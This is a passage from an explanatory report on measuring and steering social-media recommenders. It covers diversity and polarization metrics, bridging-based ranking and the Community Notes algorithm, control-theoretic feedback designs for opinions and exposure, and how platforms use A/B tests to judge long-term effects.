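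Entropy also depends on how finely engineers divide the categories. If they split football into two leagues and cookery into baking and grilling, and the varied feed has one post from each of these four new categories, its entropy rises from 2.32 to 2.72 even though the posts are the same. Engineers would also have to decide whether to measure variety for each person or across all users, since personalised podcast recommendations on Spotify narrowed what each person heard but broadened what listeners heard as a group.

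### Disagreement and hostility

Opinion polarization and affective polarization need different measures. Standard deviation can measure the spread of opinion. If half of a town puts itself at 0.4 on a tax question and the other half at 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.1. In a second town, where the halves are at 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.4. But standard deviation doesn't measure how people feel about each other, and people in the first town may detest each other even if people in the second get along.

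A standard deviation also can't distinguish two camps from an even spread. Opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29, and so do two camps at 0.21 and 0.79. The bimodality coefficient helps here. For large groups it is

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

where skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is and kurtosis how heavy its tails are. The coefficient is 1 for two equal camps, 0.56 for an even spread and 0.33 for a bell curve.

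Less disagreement is not always an improvement. Disagreement falls when everyone comes to believe the same false rumour, and it often rises when a minority starts to challenge an injustice that most people had accepted. An operator who tried to minimise disagreement would have a reason to bury that challenge.

Lower hostility is a better goal, but the usual measure, affective polarization, can be misleading. It is the gap between people's warmth toward their own side and toward the other side. If warmth toward their own side falls from 75 to 45 while warmth toward the other side stays at 25, the gap shrinks from 50 to 20, although people like their opponents no more than before. Hiding all political news might reduce hostility, but it would leave people uninformed. And some hostility is a reasonable response to what the other side has done, for instance if it has tried to take away people's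 right to vote.

### Ranking by agreement across groups

Bridging-based ranking avoids some of these problems because it doesn't try to change anyone's opinions. It favours items that people who usually disagree both approve of. Suppose two posts get these approval rates from two equally large groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 95% | 15% | 55% | 15% |
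| Post B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Post A wins if we rank by the average, and Post B wins if we rank by the minimum. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls ranking by the minimum "max-min agreement" and describes it as perhaps the simplest approach to bridging.

Post B is far from a consensus choice, since half of each group doesn't approve of it. Ranking by the minimum can favour posts that nobody minds much over posts that many people love. The score also depends on which groups we count. A post with 60% approval in two large groups and 5% in a small minority scores 5% if we include the minority and 60% if we don't.

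### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on X, uses bridging on a large scale without asking anyone which group they belong to. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if it passes a test based on this formula:

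predicted rating = μ + user intercept + note intercept + (user factor × note factor)

The number μ is a general baseline. The user intercept measures leniency, so approval from someone who finds nearly every note helpful counts for less. The factors place users and notes on a line, and their product is positive when a user and a note are on the same side. The algorithm finds whatever division best explains how people vote. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that nobody labels the sides as liberal or conservative.

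The note intercept is the part of a note's ratings that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. Training minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. The penalty weight is five times as large for intercepts, so the model explains ratings by viewpoint where possible.

To see the effect, suppose that μ is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and their factors are +1 on side A and −1 on side B. The best fit for a note is then:

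| Ratings | Share helpful | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 helpful from A, none from B | 100% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 90 helpful from A, 10 not helpful from B | 90% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 10 helpful from A, 10 helpful from B | 100% | 0.60 | 0 |

In the basic version of the algorithm, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Only the last note meets this threshold. A note with ninety supporters from one side does no better than a note with ten, so recruiting more supporters from that side doesn't help.

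The intercept differs from the minimum because it behaves like an average in which both sides count equally, however many raters each has. With many ratings from both sides, Posts A and B from the earlier example would get intercepts of about 0.15 and 0.10, so Post A would still be ahead. The system requires agreement because its threshold is high. In this example, even if side A approves unanimously, a note needs approval from about 60% of side B to reach it.

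### What the notes achieve and what they miss

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) work on Community Notes, and their paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cites outside studies of the system's effects. One found that reposts drop by 46% after a note appears, and another that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. A third judged 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate. Community Notes is also unusually open. *Request a Note* (2025) used the public code and data to reproduce 99.7% of the system's decisions.

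Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted X's Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings and found that X had published only 10.85% of 2.3 million notes. The rate was 27.2% for notes about scams, but only 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. So the system publishes a larger share of notes on subjects where people were already likely to agree.

Notes also take time to appear. In a sample from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), successful notes written by people took a median of 5.9 hours to be rated helpful. If half of a post's reposts happen before its note appears, a 46% drop in later reposts prevents only 23% of the total.

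Andreou and Sirivianos argue that a single dimension can't describe how raters disagree. Adding a second dimension clearly improved the model's predictions, while a third made little difference. They interpret the first dimension as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions. For example, if a note cites a health agency on vaccine safety, conservatives and liberals who trust the agency may both approve, while people on either side who distrust it do not.

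Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding this dimension to the model would not get the most divisive of these notes published under the current rule, because their intercepts would still be low. X would have to decide whether agreement between left and right is enough to publish a note when people remain divided over whom to trust.

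Organised groups can also try to influence the result. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its own posts as unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status after about a day. The campaign may not have been responsible, but Andreou and Sirivianos cite a simulation in which small coordinated groups could change which notes appear. Recruits from one side can't push a note over the threshold by themselves, but a group can pose as both sides by first rating other notes as each side would.

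Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to write Community Notes, though people still rate them. According to Miller and colleagues, one AI writer produced 52% of the notes that people rated helpful in June 2026 but received only 22% of the ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes another kind of note, introduced in February 2026, which X's chatbot Grok drafts and volunteers refine. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted systems similar to Community Notes.

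The main AI writer learns from notes that people previously found helpful, and it deletes its own notes, sometimes after only three ratings, if they seem unlikely to succeed. This creates a new feedback loop, in which a writer that optimises for agreement could learn to avoid subjects on which agreement is rare, even if corrections matter most there. Miller and colleagues report successful AI notes on a wide range of topics, which is somewhat reassuring, but they don't measure which notes the writer has learned not to attempt.

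### Who sets the weights

No measurement can determine how much engagement an operator should give up for one unit of welfare or agreement. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2024), Stray, Halevy and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to list what an operator might care about. They combined four earlier compilations, then discussed the result with about 40 people from companies, universities and civil society. The final list has about 30 values, including privacy, mental health, accuracy, tradition and environmental sustainability.

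Almost all the workshop participants were based in the United States. To compensate, the organisers added material from other traditions, such as African philosophies that emphasise bonds between people. Several of the paper's authors worked for Meta, Google or Spotify, which gave them practical knowledge but also an interest in the outcome. Stray and colleagues don't claim that the list is universal, and they don't assign weights. They note that values conflict, as when free expression makes some people feel threatened, and they list how to resolve such trade-offs as an open problem.

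One proposal is to let the people affected set the weights. An operator could invite a random sample of users and non-users, give them time to hear evidence, and ask them to choose between outcomes, since few people could say whether diversity deserves a weight of 0.3. Suppose the panel prefers a feed with 7 units of engagement and 3 of welfare to one with 10 of engagement and 2 of welfare. It has given up 3 units of engagement for 1 of welfare, so its weight on welfare must be more than three times its weight on engagement. More choices like this would narrow the range of possible weights.

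If a panel disagrees, the organisers could use bridging again and adopt the rule with the highest approval in whichever group approves of it least. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes a similar search for statements that both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could support. But someone still has to decide whom to invite, which feeds to compare and whether to score rules by average or minimum approval, and each of those decisions can change the result.

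Critics can object that any choice of weights is political, and that a company shouldn't decide how much its users hear from their opponents. The usual reply is that ranking by engagement is a political choice too. It sets the weight on engagement to 1 and all the others to 0, and on Twitter this made people's feeds angrier and more partisan. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, because it favors whoever posts most often.

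The reply is correct, but it doesn't justify every alternative. A company that sets out to change how people feel about a political party has a kind of power that a company optimizing for clicks doesn't, even if optimizing for clicks has political side effects. Users can also tell more easily whether a feed entertains them than whether it has made them more moderate.

Some weights are easier to defend than others. Many participants in the experiment on digital addiction were willing to pay for help in using their phones less, so an operator who provides that help is following the users' own judgement. Allcott and colleagues also report that Meta and Google lost a landmark US case in March 2026 over platforms deliberately designed to be addictive. An operator who wants to make Democrats and Republicans like each other more can't rely on the same kind of consent, because a user's agreement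 to a change in their own feed doesn't cover a change in everybody else's politics.

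## Control methods for steering a recommender

Once an operator has chosen a steering objective and its weights, it needs a way to pursue that objective in a system that reacts to the recommendations. A fixed rule, such as a permanent bonus for small creators, is unreliable because the right bonus depends on what everybody else posts and clicks. A controller measures how far the system is from its goal and adjusts the recommendations to close the gap. The simplest controllers only count how often each group of items appears, while the most demanding need a model of how every user's opinions respond to friends and the feed.

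### Boosting items that lag behind

De Pasquale and colleagues describe a proportional controller, which corrects an error in proportion to its size. The operator sets a target for the exposure a group of items should get over T rounds. Before each ranking, the controller compares the group's exposure so far with what it would be if the group were moving toward the target at an even pace. If the group lags, its items get a boost:

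boost in round t = gain × max(0, target × (t − 1)/T − exposure so far)

The recommender then ranks items by relevance plus boost. Suppose a feed has one slot and runs for ten rounds. Items from group A have a relevance of 0.6 and items from group B 0.5, so without a controller B would never appear. The operator wants B shown three times and sets the gain to 0.4.

| Round | Even pace for B | B's showings so far | Boost | B's score | Shown |
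|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | A |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.62 | **B** |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | A |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | A |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.58 | A |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | **B** |
| 7 | 1.8 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | A |
| 8 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.54 | A |
| 9 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.66 | **B** |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | A |

B appears in rounds 2, 6 and 9. Total relevance is 7 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.7 instead of 6, a loss of 5%. No constant boost could have hit the target, because B never appears when the boost is below 0.1 and appears in every round when it is above 0.1.

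The gain determines how far B has to lag before it appears. With a gain of 0.4, B has to be more than 0.25 showings behind. With a gain of 0.05, it has to be more than 2 showings behind, so it appears only once, in round 8, and misses the target.

A high gain reaches the target but can promote posts in rounds when they are less relevant. Suppose B's posts are about sport, with a relevance of 0.58 in rounds 4, 7 and 10, when sports fans visit, and 0.3 in the other rounds.

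| Rule | When B appears | Relevance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.4 | Rounds 4, 7 and 10 | 1% |
| Gain of 4 | Rounds 2, 5 and 8 | 15% |
| B gets a 30% chance in every round | At random | 11% on average |

With the lower gain, the boost lifts B above A only in rounds when B is nearly as relevant. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest that operators could do even better by setting the pace from a forecast of demand instead of keeping it even.

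### The boost as a price

Researchers first proposed this controller as a rule of thumb. Later work derived it from the problem of maximising relevance subject to an exposure target. The derivation uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that puts a price on missing the target. In the example, the quantity to maximise becomes

total relevance − λ × (3 − showings of B)

For a given λ, showing B adds 0.5 + λ and showing A adds 0.6. The best choice is therefore to rank by relevance plus λ, which means that λ acts as a boost. A gradient step then updates λ after every round:

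new λ = old λ + 0.4 × (0.3 − showings of B in that round)

B needs an average of 0.3 showings per round to stay on pace. The multiplier rises by 0.12 after a round without B and falls by 0.28 after a round with B. After t − 1 rounds, these steps add up to 0.4 × (0.3 × (t − 1) − showings so far), which equals the controller's boost whenever B lags.

The match holds only if engineers let the running total go below zero and keep only the boost at zero or above. Many optimization methods instead reset a multiplier to zero whenever a step would make it negative. That would erase the record of B being ahead of pace, and B would appear in every even round, for a total of five showings instead of three.

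An operator who knew everyone's relevance scores in advance could also compute the best rankings directly. There are too many possible rankings to compare one by one, so engineers choose the probability that each item takes each position. This turns the problem into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. A theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that some random mix of rankings produces those probabilities. For example, if one of two items should be first 70% of the time, the system puts it first 70% of the time and second otherwise, so the targets hold on average. The proportional controller needs much less information, just current scores and a running count, and it adds very little computation to each ranking.

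Neither method determines whether B should get three showings or five. De Pasquale and colleagues propose a slower layer of control that sets these targets by adding up future benefits, with later months counting for less. Suppose that supporting a group of niche creators reduces users' benefit by 5 units a month for three months and then raises it by 2 units a month indefinitely. If each month counts for 90% as much as the one before, the gains total 14.6 units and the losses 13.6, so the support is worthwhile. At 85%, the gains total 8.2 and the losses 12.9, so the operator should let the creators leave. Unlike the fast layer, this layer also needs a forecast of how people will react to each target.

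### Opinions as the thing to control

Mariano and Frasca (2026) address this harder problem for opinions in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*. They use optimal control, which means finding the recommendations that minimise a total cost over all future time, given a model of how the system changes.

In their model, four things pull on a user's opinion. For user i and a single topic, three of them are

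rate of change of x_i = Σ w_ij (x_j − x_i) + a_i (b_i − x_i) + (u_i − x_i)

The first term is the pull of other users j, whose influence on the user is w_ij. The second is the pull of the user's inner belief b_i, with strength a_i, and the third is the pull of the recommended stance u_i. When there are several topics, a fourth term lets a user's opinion on one topic affect their opinion on another, as when beliefs about climate science affect their view of a carbon tax.

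The cost at each moment, for one user and one topic, is

−e·x·u + p·x² + d·(x − x_eq)² + c·u²

The first term rewards engagement, defined as agreement between the user and the recommendation. The weight p sets the penalty for extreme opinions, and d sets the penalty for drift from x_eq, the opinion the user would settle on without recommendations. The weight c sets the penalty for strong recommendations, to avoid overexposing people. Another term discourages giving connected people very different recommendations.

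The polarization term measures how far opinions are from zero, not from each other. If everyone held the same extreme opinion, measured polarization would be high even though nobody disagreed.

### How much weight engagement can bear

With the same weights for every user and topic, Mariano and Frasca's condition for a well-behaved system is

p + d > e² / (4c)

The condition comes from considering a recommender that optimizes only for the present moment. For an opinion x, its best recommendation is u = e·x/(2c), which yields a net reward of e²x²/(4c). The penalties for extremity and drift grow as (p + d)x². If the reward grows faster, the recommender gains from extreme users, and it gains more the more extreme they are. Because e is squared, doubling the weight on engagement requires four times the penalties. When weights differ between users or topics, the condition compares the smallest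 penalties with the largest engagement weight, so one badly chosen weight is enough to violate it.

For a user with a neutral inner belief of strength 1 and no friends on the platform, p + d is 1 and c is 1, so the condition requires e to be less than 2. Solving the model for this user gives the following policies.

| Engagement weight e | Stance recommended to a user with opinion x | Opinion left after one unit of time |
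|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24x | 11% |
| 1 | 0.27x | 18% |
| 2 | x | 37% |
| 2.4 | 1.55x | 64% |
| 3 | No best policy exists | |

When the weight on engagement, e, is 0, the recommender shows mild content from the side opposite the user's. When e is 1, it shows content from the user's own side that is milder than the user's opinion. When e is 2, it shows content that matches the user's opinion, and the opinion fades as it would without recommendations. When e is above 2, it shows content more extreme than the user's opinion.

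The opinion still fades at 2.4, where the condition is broken, so the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. But at 3, an operator could hold the user's opinion at 1 by recommending a stance of 2 and gain 1 unit of reward per unit of time. Holding it at 10 would gain 100 units, so no policy is best.

Mariano and Frasca's *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (July 2026) catalogues what can happen outside the safe region. In one case, a policy is optimal even though it lets opinions grow forever. We can simplify this case to the user above by setting the cost to (u − 3x)², which corresponds to e = 6, p + d = 9 and c = 1. The cost is zero whenever the recommender shows three times the user's own stance, so this is the optimal policy. The opinion then grows by a factor of 2.7 per unit of time while the cost stays at zero.

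In another case, the cost approaches a limit that no policy reaches. A user starts with an opinion of 1, and the recommender can choose how quickly it fades. A fading rate of 0.1 gives a cost of −0.95, and a rate of 0.01 gives a better cost of −0.995. If the opinion does not fade at all, the cost jumps to 0. The operator can therefore improve any policy under which the opinion fades by making it fade slightly more slowly.

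A third example has ten connected users and two topics. Under the supposedly optimal policy, differences between users on the first topic stay limited, but their average opinion eventually doubles about every 1.4 units of time. An operator who measured only disagreement would miss the whole group's move to an extreme. In another example, with two linked topics, the optimal policy steadies one opinion and lets the other grow without limit. For some weights, the standard method yields no steady policy because it can't offset the constant pull of people's inner beliefs.

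The July paper also penalizes the distance between the recommended stance and the user's opinion. This is a limited safeguard because it discourages moderate recommendations to extreme users as much as extreme recommendations to moderate users. In the one-user example, the condition still requires e to be below 2, however large the new penalty is.

Opinions that grow without limit are an artefact of the model, because real recommenders can't show a post with a stance of 10. Mariano and Frasca acknowledge that they place no limits on the recommendations. On a platform with a finite catalogue, the equivalent failure would be users getting stuck on the most extreme content available.

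### Doing it with local information

Even with well-chosen weights, the optimal policy is impractical on a large platform because each recommendation can depend on everyone's opinions. For a million users and ten topics, the table of feedback coefficients would have 10¹⁴ entries. If each person's recommendations could depend on only 200 people, the table would have 2 × 10¹⁰ entries.

In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (September 2026), Mariano and Frasca work out such local controllers. They assume the weights are in the safe region, which lets them split the problem in two. The operator first finds the best opinions for the system to settle at, then designs a rule that brings the system to them.

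Take the user from the table, with e at 1 and p and d both 0.5, but with an inner belief of 0.5 instead of 0. Without recommendations, this user would settle at 0.5. The cheapest resting point turns out to be an opinion of 0.33, which the recommender maintains by showing an average stance of 0.17. The feedback rule is then

recommended stance = 0.17 + 0.27 × (opinion − 0.33)

The best control rule is much harder to find when the rule can use only certain opinions. Mariano and Frasca replace this problem with two easier ones. One minimises a guaranteed upper limit on the cost of reaching the resting point, and the other minimises an average of that cost over many starting points. Both produce stable controllers that reach the same resting point as the unrestricted controller, but at a higher cost because they use only local information.

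Engineers can also check stability separately within overlapping clusters of users. If every cluster passes, the whole system is stable, but the checks can be too strict and reject a controller that would have worked. Finding the resting point requires coordination even between some users who never interact, because two users who influence the same third person affect each other's optimum.

### Steering by measurement

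All these designs require a model of how opinions move, but feedback optimization can work with just an estimate of how the outcome responds to changes in the ranking. The operator changes the ranking a little, measures the outcome, and uses the estimate to decide on the next change.

Suppose u is the strength of an intervention, such as a bonus for bridging posts, and y is hostility in a survey, with 1 as today's level. The operator wants to minimise y² + u², because the intervention has a cost of its own. In truth, y = 1 − 0.5u, which makes 0.4 the best strength. An operator who plans from a faulty model that puts hostility at 0.5 − 0.5u would choose 0.2 and stay there. With feedback, the operator repeats the step

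new u = u − 0.5 × (u + s × y)

where s is the estimated effect of u on hostility, here −0.5. Starting from 0.2, u goes to 0.325, 0.372, 0.389 and on to 0.4. The operator never has to correct the faulty baseline, because each measurement of y already includes the true one.

| Estimated effect | True effect | Final strength | Final hostility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
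| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.22 |

A controller that underestimates an intervention's effect by 40% still achieves most of the benefit. But if the estimate has the wrong sign, the controller responds to rising hostility with more of what causes it. This could happen if the intervention shows people more posts from the other side and they react against those posts.

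Mariano and Frasca summarise two earlier designs for networks in which people's opinions settle somewhere between their inner beliefs and the opinions around them. In *Control strategies for recommendation systems in social networks* (2024), Sprenger and colleagues tried one controller that needs no model and another that uses model predictive control. The second controller plans several steps ahead within set limits, carries out the first step, then measures again and makes a new plan. In *Network-aware recommender system via online feedback optimization* (2026), Chandrasekaran and colleagues use click data that arrives while the system runs to balance engagement against polarization. They prove that their controller is stable and reaches the optimum if opinions follow the assumed model.

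Planning ahead does not by itself prevent harm. In the earlier example of a viewer who slowly comes to like quarrels, a controller that maximised clicks over the next five rounds would choose the varied feed, but one that maximised them over seven would choose the quarrels.

### What knowledge of the network adds

According to De Pasquale and colleagues, studies have found that a recommender can get a significantly better trade-off between engagement and polarization if it takes the social network into account.

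A small example shows why. One user has ten followers, and everyone's inner belief is 0.8. The user's opinion is 80% inner belief and 20% the average stance in her feed. Each follower's opinion is 50% inner belief, 30% the user's opinion and 20% the average stance in their own feed. At first, every feed has an average stance of 0.8. If the operator replaces one follower's feed with neutral content, that follower's opinion falls by 0.16 and nobody else's changes. If the operator replaces the followed user's feed instead, her opinion falls by 0.16 and each follower's falls by 0.048. The total shift is then 0.64, four times as large, although only one person loses their preferred feed in either case.

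The user would get a less relevant feed because of her influence, even though her views are no more extreme than her followers'. The operator also has to know who influences whom, which is harder to establish than who follows whom. If the ten followers already shared her views before they followed her and ignore her posts, there is no extra effect.

A recommender can also change the network itself. Mariano and Frasca mention work by Kühne and colleagues (2025) that aims to reduce polarization and disagreement by adjusting how strongly users influence one another, rather than by choosing a stance for each user's feed.

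### Reducing harm when tastes move

Some operators care less about opinions than about harmful content, such as posts that promote dangerous diets. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee et al., 2024) studies policies that balance clicks against harm when recommendations also change what users are inclined to consume.

An invented example shows how changing tastes can affect the decision. Suppose a user clicks on 40% of ordinary posts, while their click rate for harmful posts eventually settles at 10% plus 0.8 times the harmful posts' share of the feed.

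| Harmful share of the feed | Clicks per 100 posts if tastes stayed as they are | Clicks per 100 posts once tastes settle | Harmful clicks once tastes settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (now) | 45 | 45 | 25 |
| 20% | 42 | 37 | 5 |
| 0% | 40 | 40 | 0 |

An operator who assumed fixed tastes would expect to lose 3 clicks by cutting harmful posts to 20%. The actual loss is 8 clicks, because the user loses interest in the harmful posts that remain. Removing them entirely results in more clicks and less harm than the partial cut. But an operator who proceeded in small steps might see clicks fall from 45 to 37 and conclude that going further would reduce them even more.

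### What a controller can't see

A platform knows exactly how often it has shown each group's posts, so it can measure exposure directly, but it can't measure opinions this way. Mariano and Frasca assume that the recommender has complete data on users' opinions and on a network that never changes. They concede that a platform would have to estimate both from sparse and noisy data, and they suggest studying incomplete observation as a natural next step.

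Estimating opinions from clicks requires an assumption about why people click. In the earlier model by Rossi and colleagues, a user who clicks on 65 of 100 positive articles has an estimated opinion of 0.3, with a margin of error of about 0.19. But if this user clicks on articles that annoy them, the same 65 clicks imply an opinion of −0.3. More data would shrink the margin of error without correcting the sign. A controller that tried to moderate this user's views would then make them more extreme.

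Surveys avoid that problem but are expensive. To reliably detect a change of 0.02 standard deviations in hostility, an operator would need roughly 39,000 answers from each of two randomly chosen groups. A controller that adjusted several aspects of the ranking would need such an estimate for each one, and new estimates as users changed.

The models are also very simple. De Pasquale and colleagues say this is deliberate, because if even simple dynamics produce runaway loops, more complicated systems deserve a closer look. That argument justifies using the models as warnings, but it doesn't justify relying on the controllers, because a design that is provably stable in a simple model may not be stable on a real platform with effects the model leaves out. De Pasquale and colleagues accept much of this. They say that recommenders rely on models far less reliable than those in traditional control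 engineering, and they list the scarcity of validated models as a major challenge. The evidence that these controllers would improve opinions comes mostly from simulations, many of them built on the same assumptions as the controllers.

### Delay

Delays can make a sensible controller unstable. Suppose an operator wants to reduce hostility by 10 points and each month changes the ranking by enough to remove 80% of the gap in the latest survey. If survey results are immediate, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, then to 0.4. If they are two months old, the operator keeps correcting a gap that has already closed. Hostility falls to 15.6 points below the target after four months, rises to 21.5 points above it after eight, and continues to swing more widely.

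The usual remedy is to make smaller corrections. If the operator removes 20% of the measured gap each month, hostility comes within half a point of the target after six months, even with the delay. With a two-month delay, removing more than about 62% of the gap each month makes the system unstable.

On a real platform, much of the delay comes from people rather than surveys. Creators may take months to adapt to a ranking, and by then the operator may have changed it again. The operator could make corrections even more slowly to allow for this, but the system might then react too slowly to an election campaign.

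### The same controller with another goal

A controller that can reduce polarization can also increase it. In Mariano and Frasca's cost function, an operator could replace x_eq, the opinion a user would hold without recommendations, with any opinion the operator prefers. For example, if the user's inner belief is neutral, the preferred opinion is 0.5, d is 3, e and c are 1, and p is 0, the best policy shows content with an average stance of 0.6 and moves the user's opinion to 0.3.

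These weights easily satisfy the stability condition, since 3 is greater than 0.25. The condition protects an operator from an objective that produces unintended opinions, but an objective can satisfy it whether it protects users' opinions or replaces them. Mariano and Frasca describe the weights as the platform's normative choices and treat them as given.

Better knowledge of the network makes this problem worse. The operator who could moderate the views of eleven people by changing one person's feed could use the same method to radicalise them, and the other ten would find nothing unusual in their own feeds.

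## How platform operators adjust a recommender

Large platforms adjust their recommenders mainly by trial and error. An engineer proposes a change, such as a higher weight on replies, and the company runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users while others keep the old one. Staff compare how the two groups behave, then launch the change for everyone or drop it. In effect, the staff act as the controller, using the tests as measurements.

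Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. The paper records what experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop.

### From a company goal to a ranking weight

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. A version appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Ranking by engagement and non-engagement signals*. The paper distinguishes four levels at which a platform can pursue a goal.

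| Level | Typical measure | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Daily users, revenue | Quarters or years |
| Team goal | Difference from a group that got none of the new features | 6 to 12 months |
| Launch decision | Difference in clicks, views or quality in an A/B test | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Ranking formula | Predicted probability of a click | One post |

Each level is a proxy for the one above it. Executives care most about retention, meaning whether people keep using the platform, and Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that they would give up a lot of engagement to increase retention. But a two-week test provides little evidence about who will still be using the platform next year, so teams look at clicks and views instead.

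The comparison group at the team level is called a holdout. Facebook runs thousands of tests at any time, and Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a group of its users who see none of the tested changes. The company can use this group to measure the combined effect of many launches, but not to tell which launch was responsible.

### Tests that end before users adapt

Participants in the 2026 workshop said that a ranking change on social media can take around a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test captures 15% of it and a two-week test 28%. An operator needs about 13 times as many users to detect the effect at 28% of its final size as to detect it at full size.

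The effect of a change can also shrink over time. At Pinterest, notification badges raised daily use by 7% at first, but by only 2.5% in the long run.

Most participants thought that effects rarely change direction. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. That is reassuring for routine changes, but a company that ran 10,000 tests a year at the same rate would still make 500 decisions that it would have reversed after another six weeks. Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of what people see, which is what an operator with social goals would want to change.

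| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, for a test group | Views up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout's after three months |
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent above the control group's after a year |

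An operator who judged the YouTube change after three weeks would have dropped it. We don't know how often poor early results reverse, because companies usually stop tests that look bad and never see what would have happened later. But surprising reversals are more likely to be written up than tests that went as expected.

### Google's advertising experiments

Google's search advertising team developed an early method for measuring slow effects. Users who see many poor advertisements gradually learn to ignore all advertisements. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the team separated this learning from the immediate effect of showing more advertisements.

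Suppose one group sees twice as many advertisements as another for three months, and then both groups see the same number. If the first group now clicks on 4.5% of them and the second on 5%, the difference must come from what people learned earlier, because both groups are now seeing the same thing.

This design produces no result until the three months are over. The team therefore added a third group of users, newly selected each day, who see the extra advertisements for that day only. Comparing this group with users who have seen extra advertisements for weeks shows how much the longer exposure has changed users' behavior so far. In ten such studies, users' willingness to click approached a new equilibrium roughly exponentially.

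The quality of the advertisements people had seen predicted the direction of the change. Google responded by roughly halving the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. This is the company's account of its own product. Annoying people also lost the company money in this case, which is not true of every harm from a recommender.

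### Why one recommendation teaches so little

A recommender that learns by itself faces the same difficulty with slow effects. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, describe a user who can receive "chocolate", which is immediately appealing but lowers satisfaction with the service over time, or "kale", which does the opposite. Expected engagement is the item's appeal multiplied by the user's satisfaction s. Satisfaction depends on the user's past exposure p:

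p(t+1) = βp(t) + 1 for kale, or βp(t) − 1 for chocolate

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−τp))

The number β determines how slowly old items fade from memory, and τ determines how strongly exposure affects satisfaction. The table is based on an assumed appeal of 1 for chocolate and 0.6 for kale, with β = 0.99 and τ = 0.02.

| Items seen so far | Engagement with an all-chocolate feed | Engagement with an all-kale feed |
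|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Long run | 0.12 | 0.53 |

A test that ended after 20 items would favour chocolate. The best policy in the model gives kale to dissatisfied users and chocolate to satisfied ones.

Learning this policy from individual recommendations is hard because replacing one chocolate item with kale changes satisfaction by only 0.01. If responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting that difference reliably would require about 39,000 responses per group. After 50 items of the same kind in a row, the difference is 0.38, and fewer than 30 responses per group would be enough.

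In advantage amplification, Mladenov and colleagues make the recommender stick with one kind of action for a while, or penalize it slightly for switching. The recommender then reacts more slowly when a user's state changes, but they prove that the resulting loss is limited if satisfaction changes slowly. Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations, which show why slow effects are easy to miss but not how large they are on a real platform.

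### Predicting the long run from a short test

Since few tests can run for months, companies look for early measures that predict later ones. Sigerson and colleagues found that the simplest option, using the early value of the measure the company cares about, is often hard to beat. Elaborate formulas may predict slightly better, but staff distrust a number when nobody can explain why it changed. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) presents a method that Microsoft has used to detect changes in user behaviour within short tests, but seasonal changes can distort its results.

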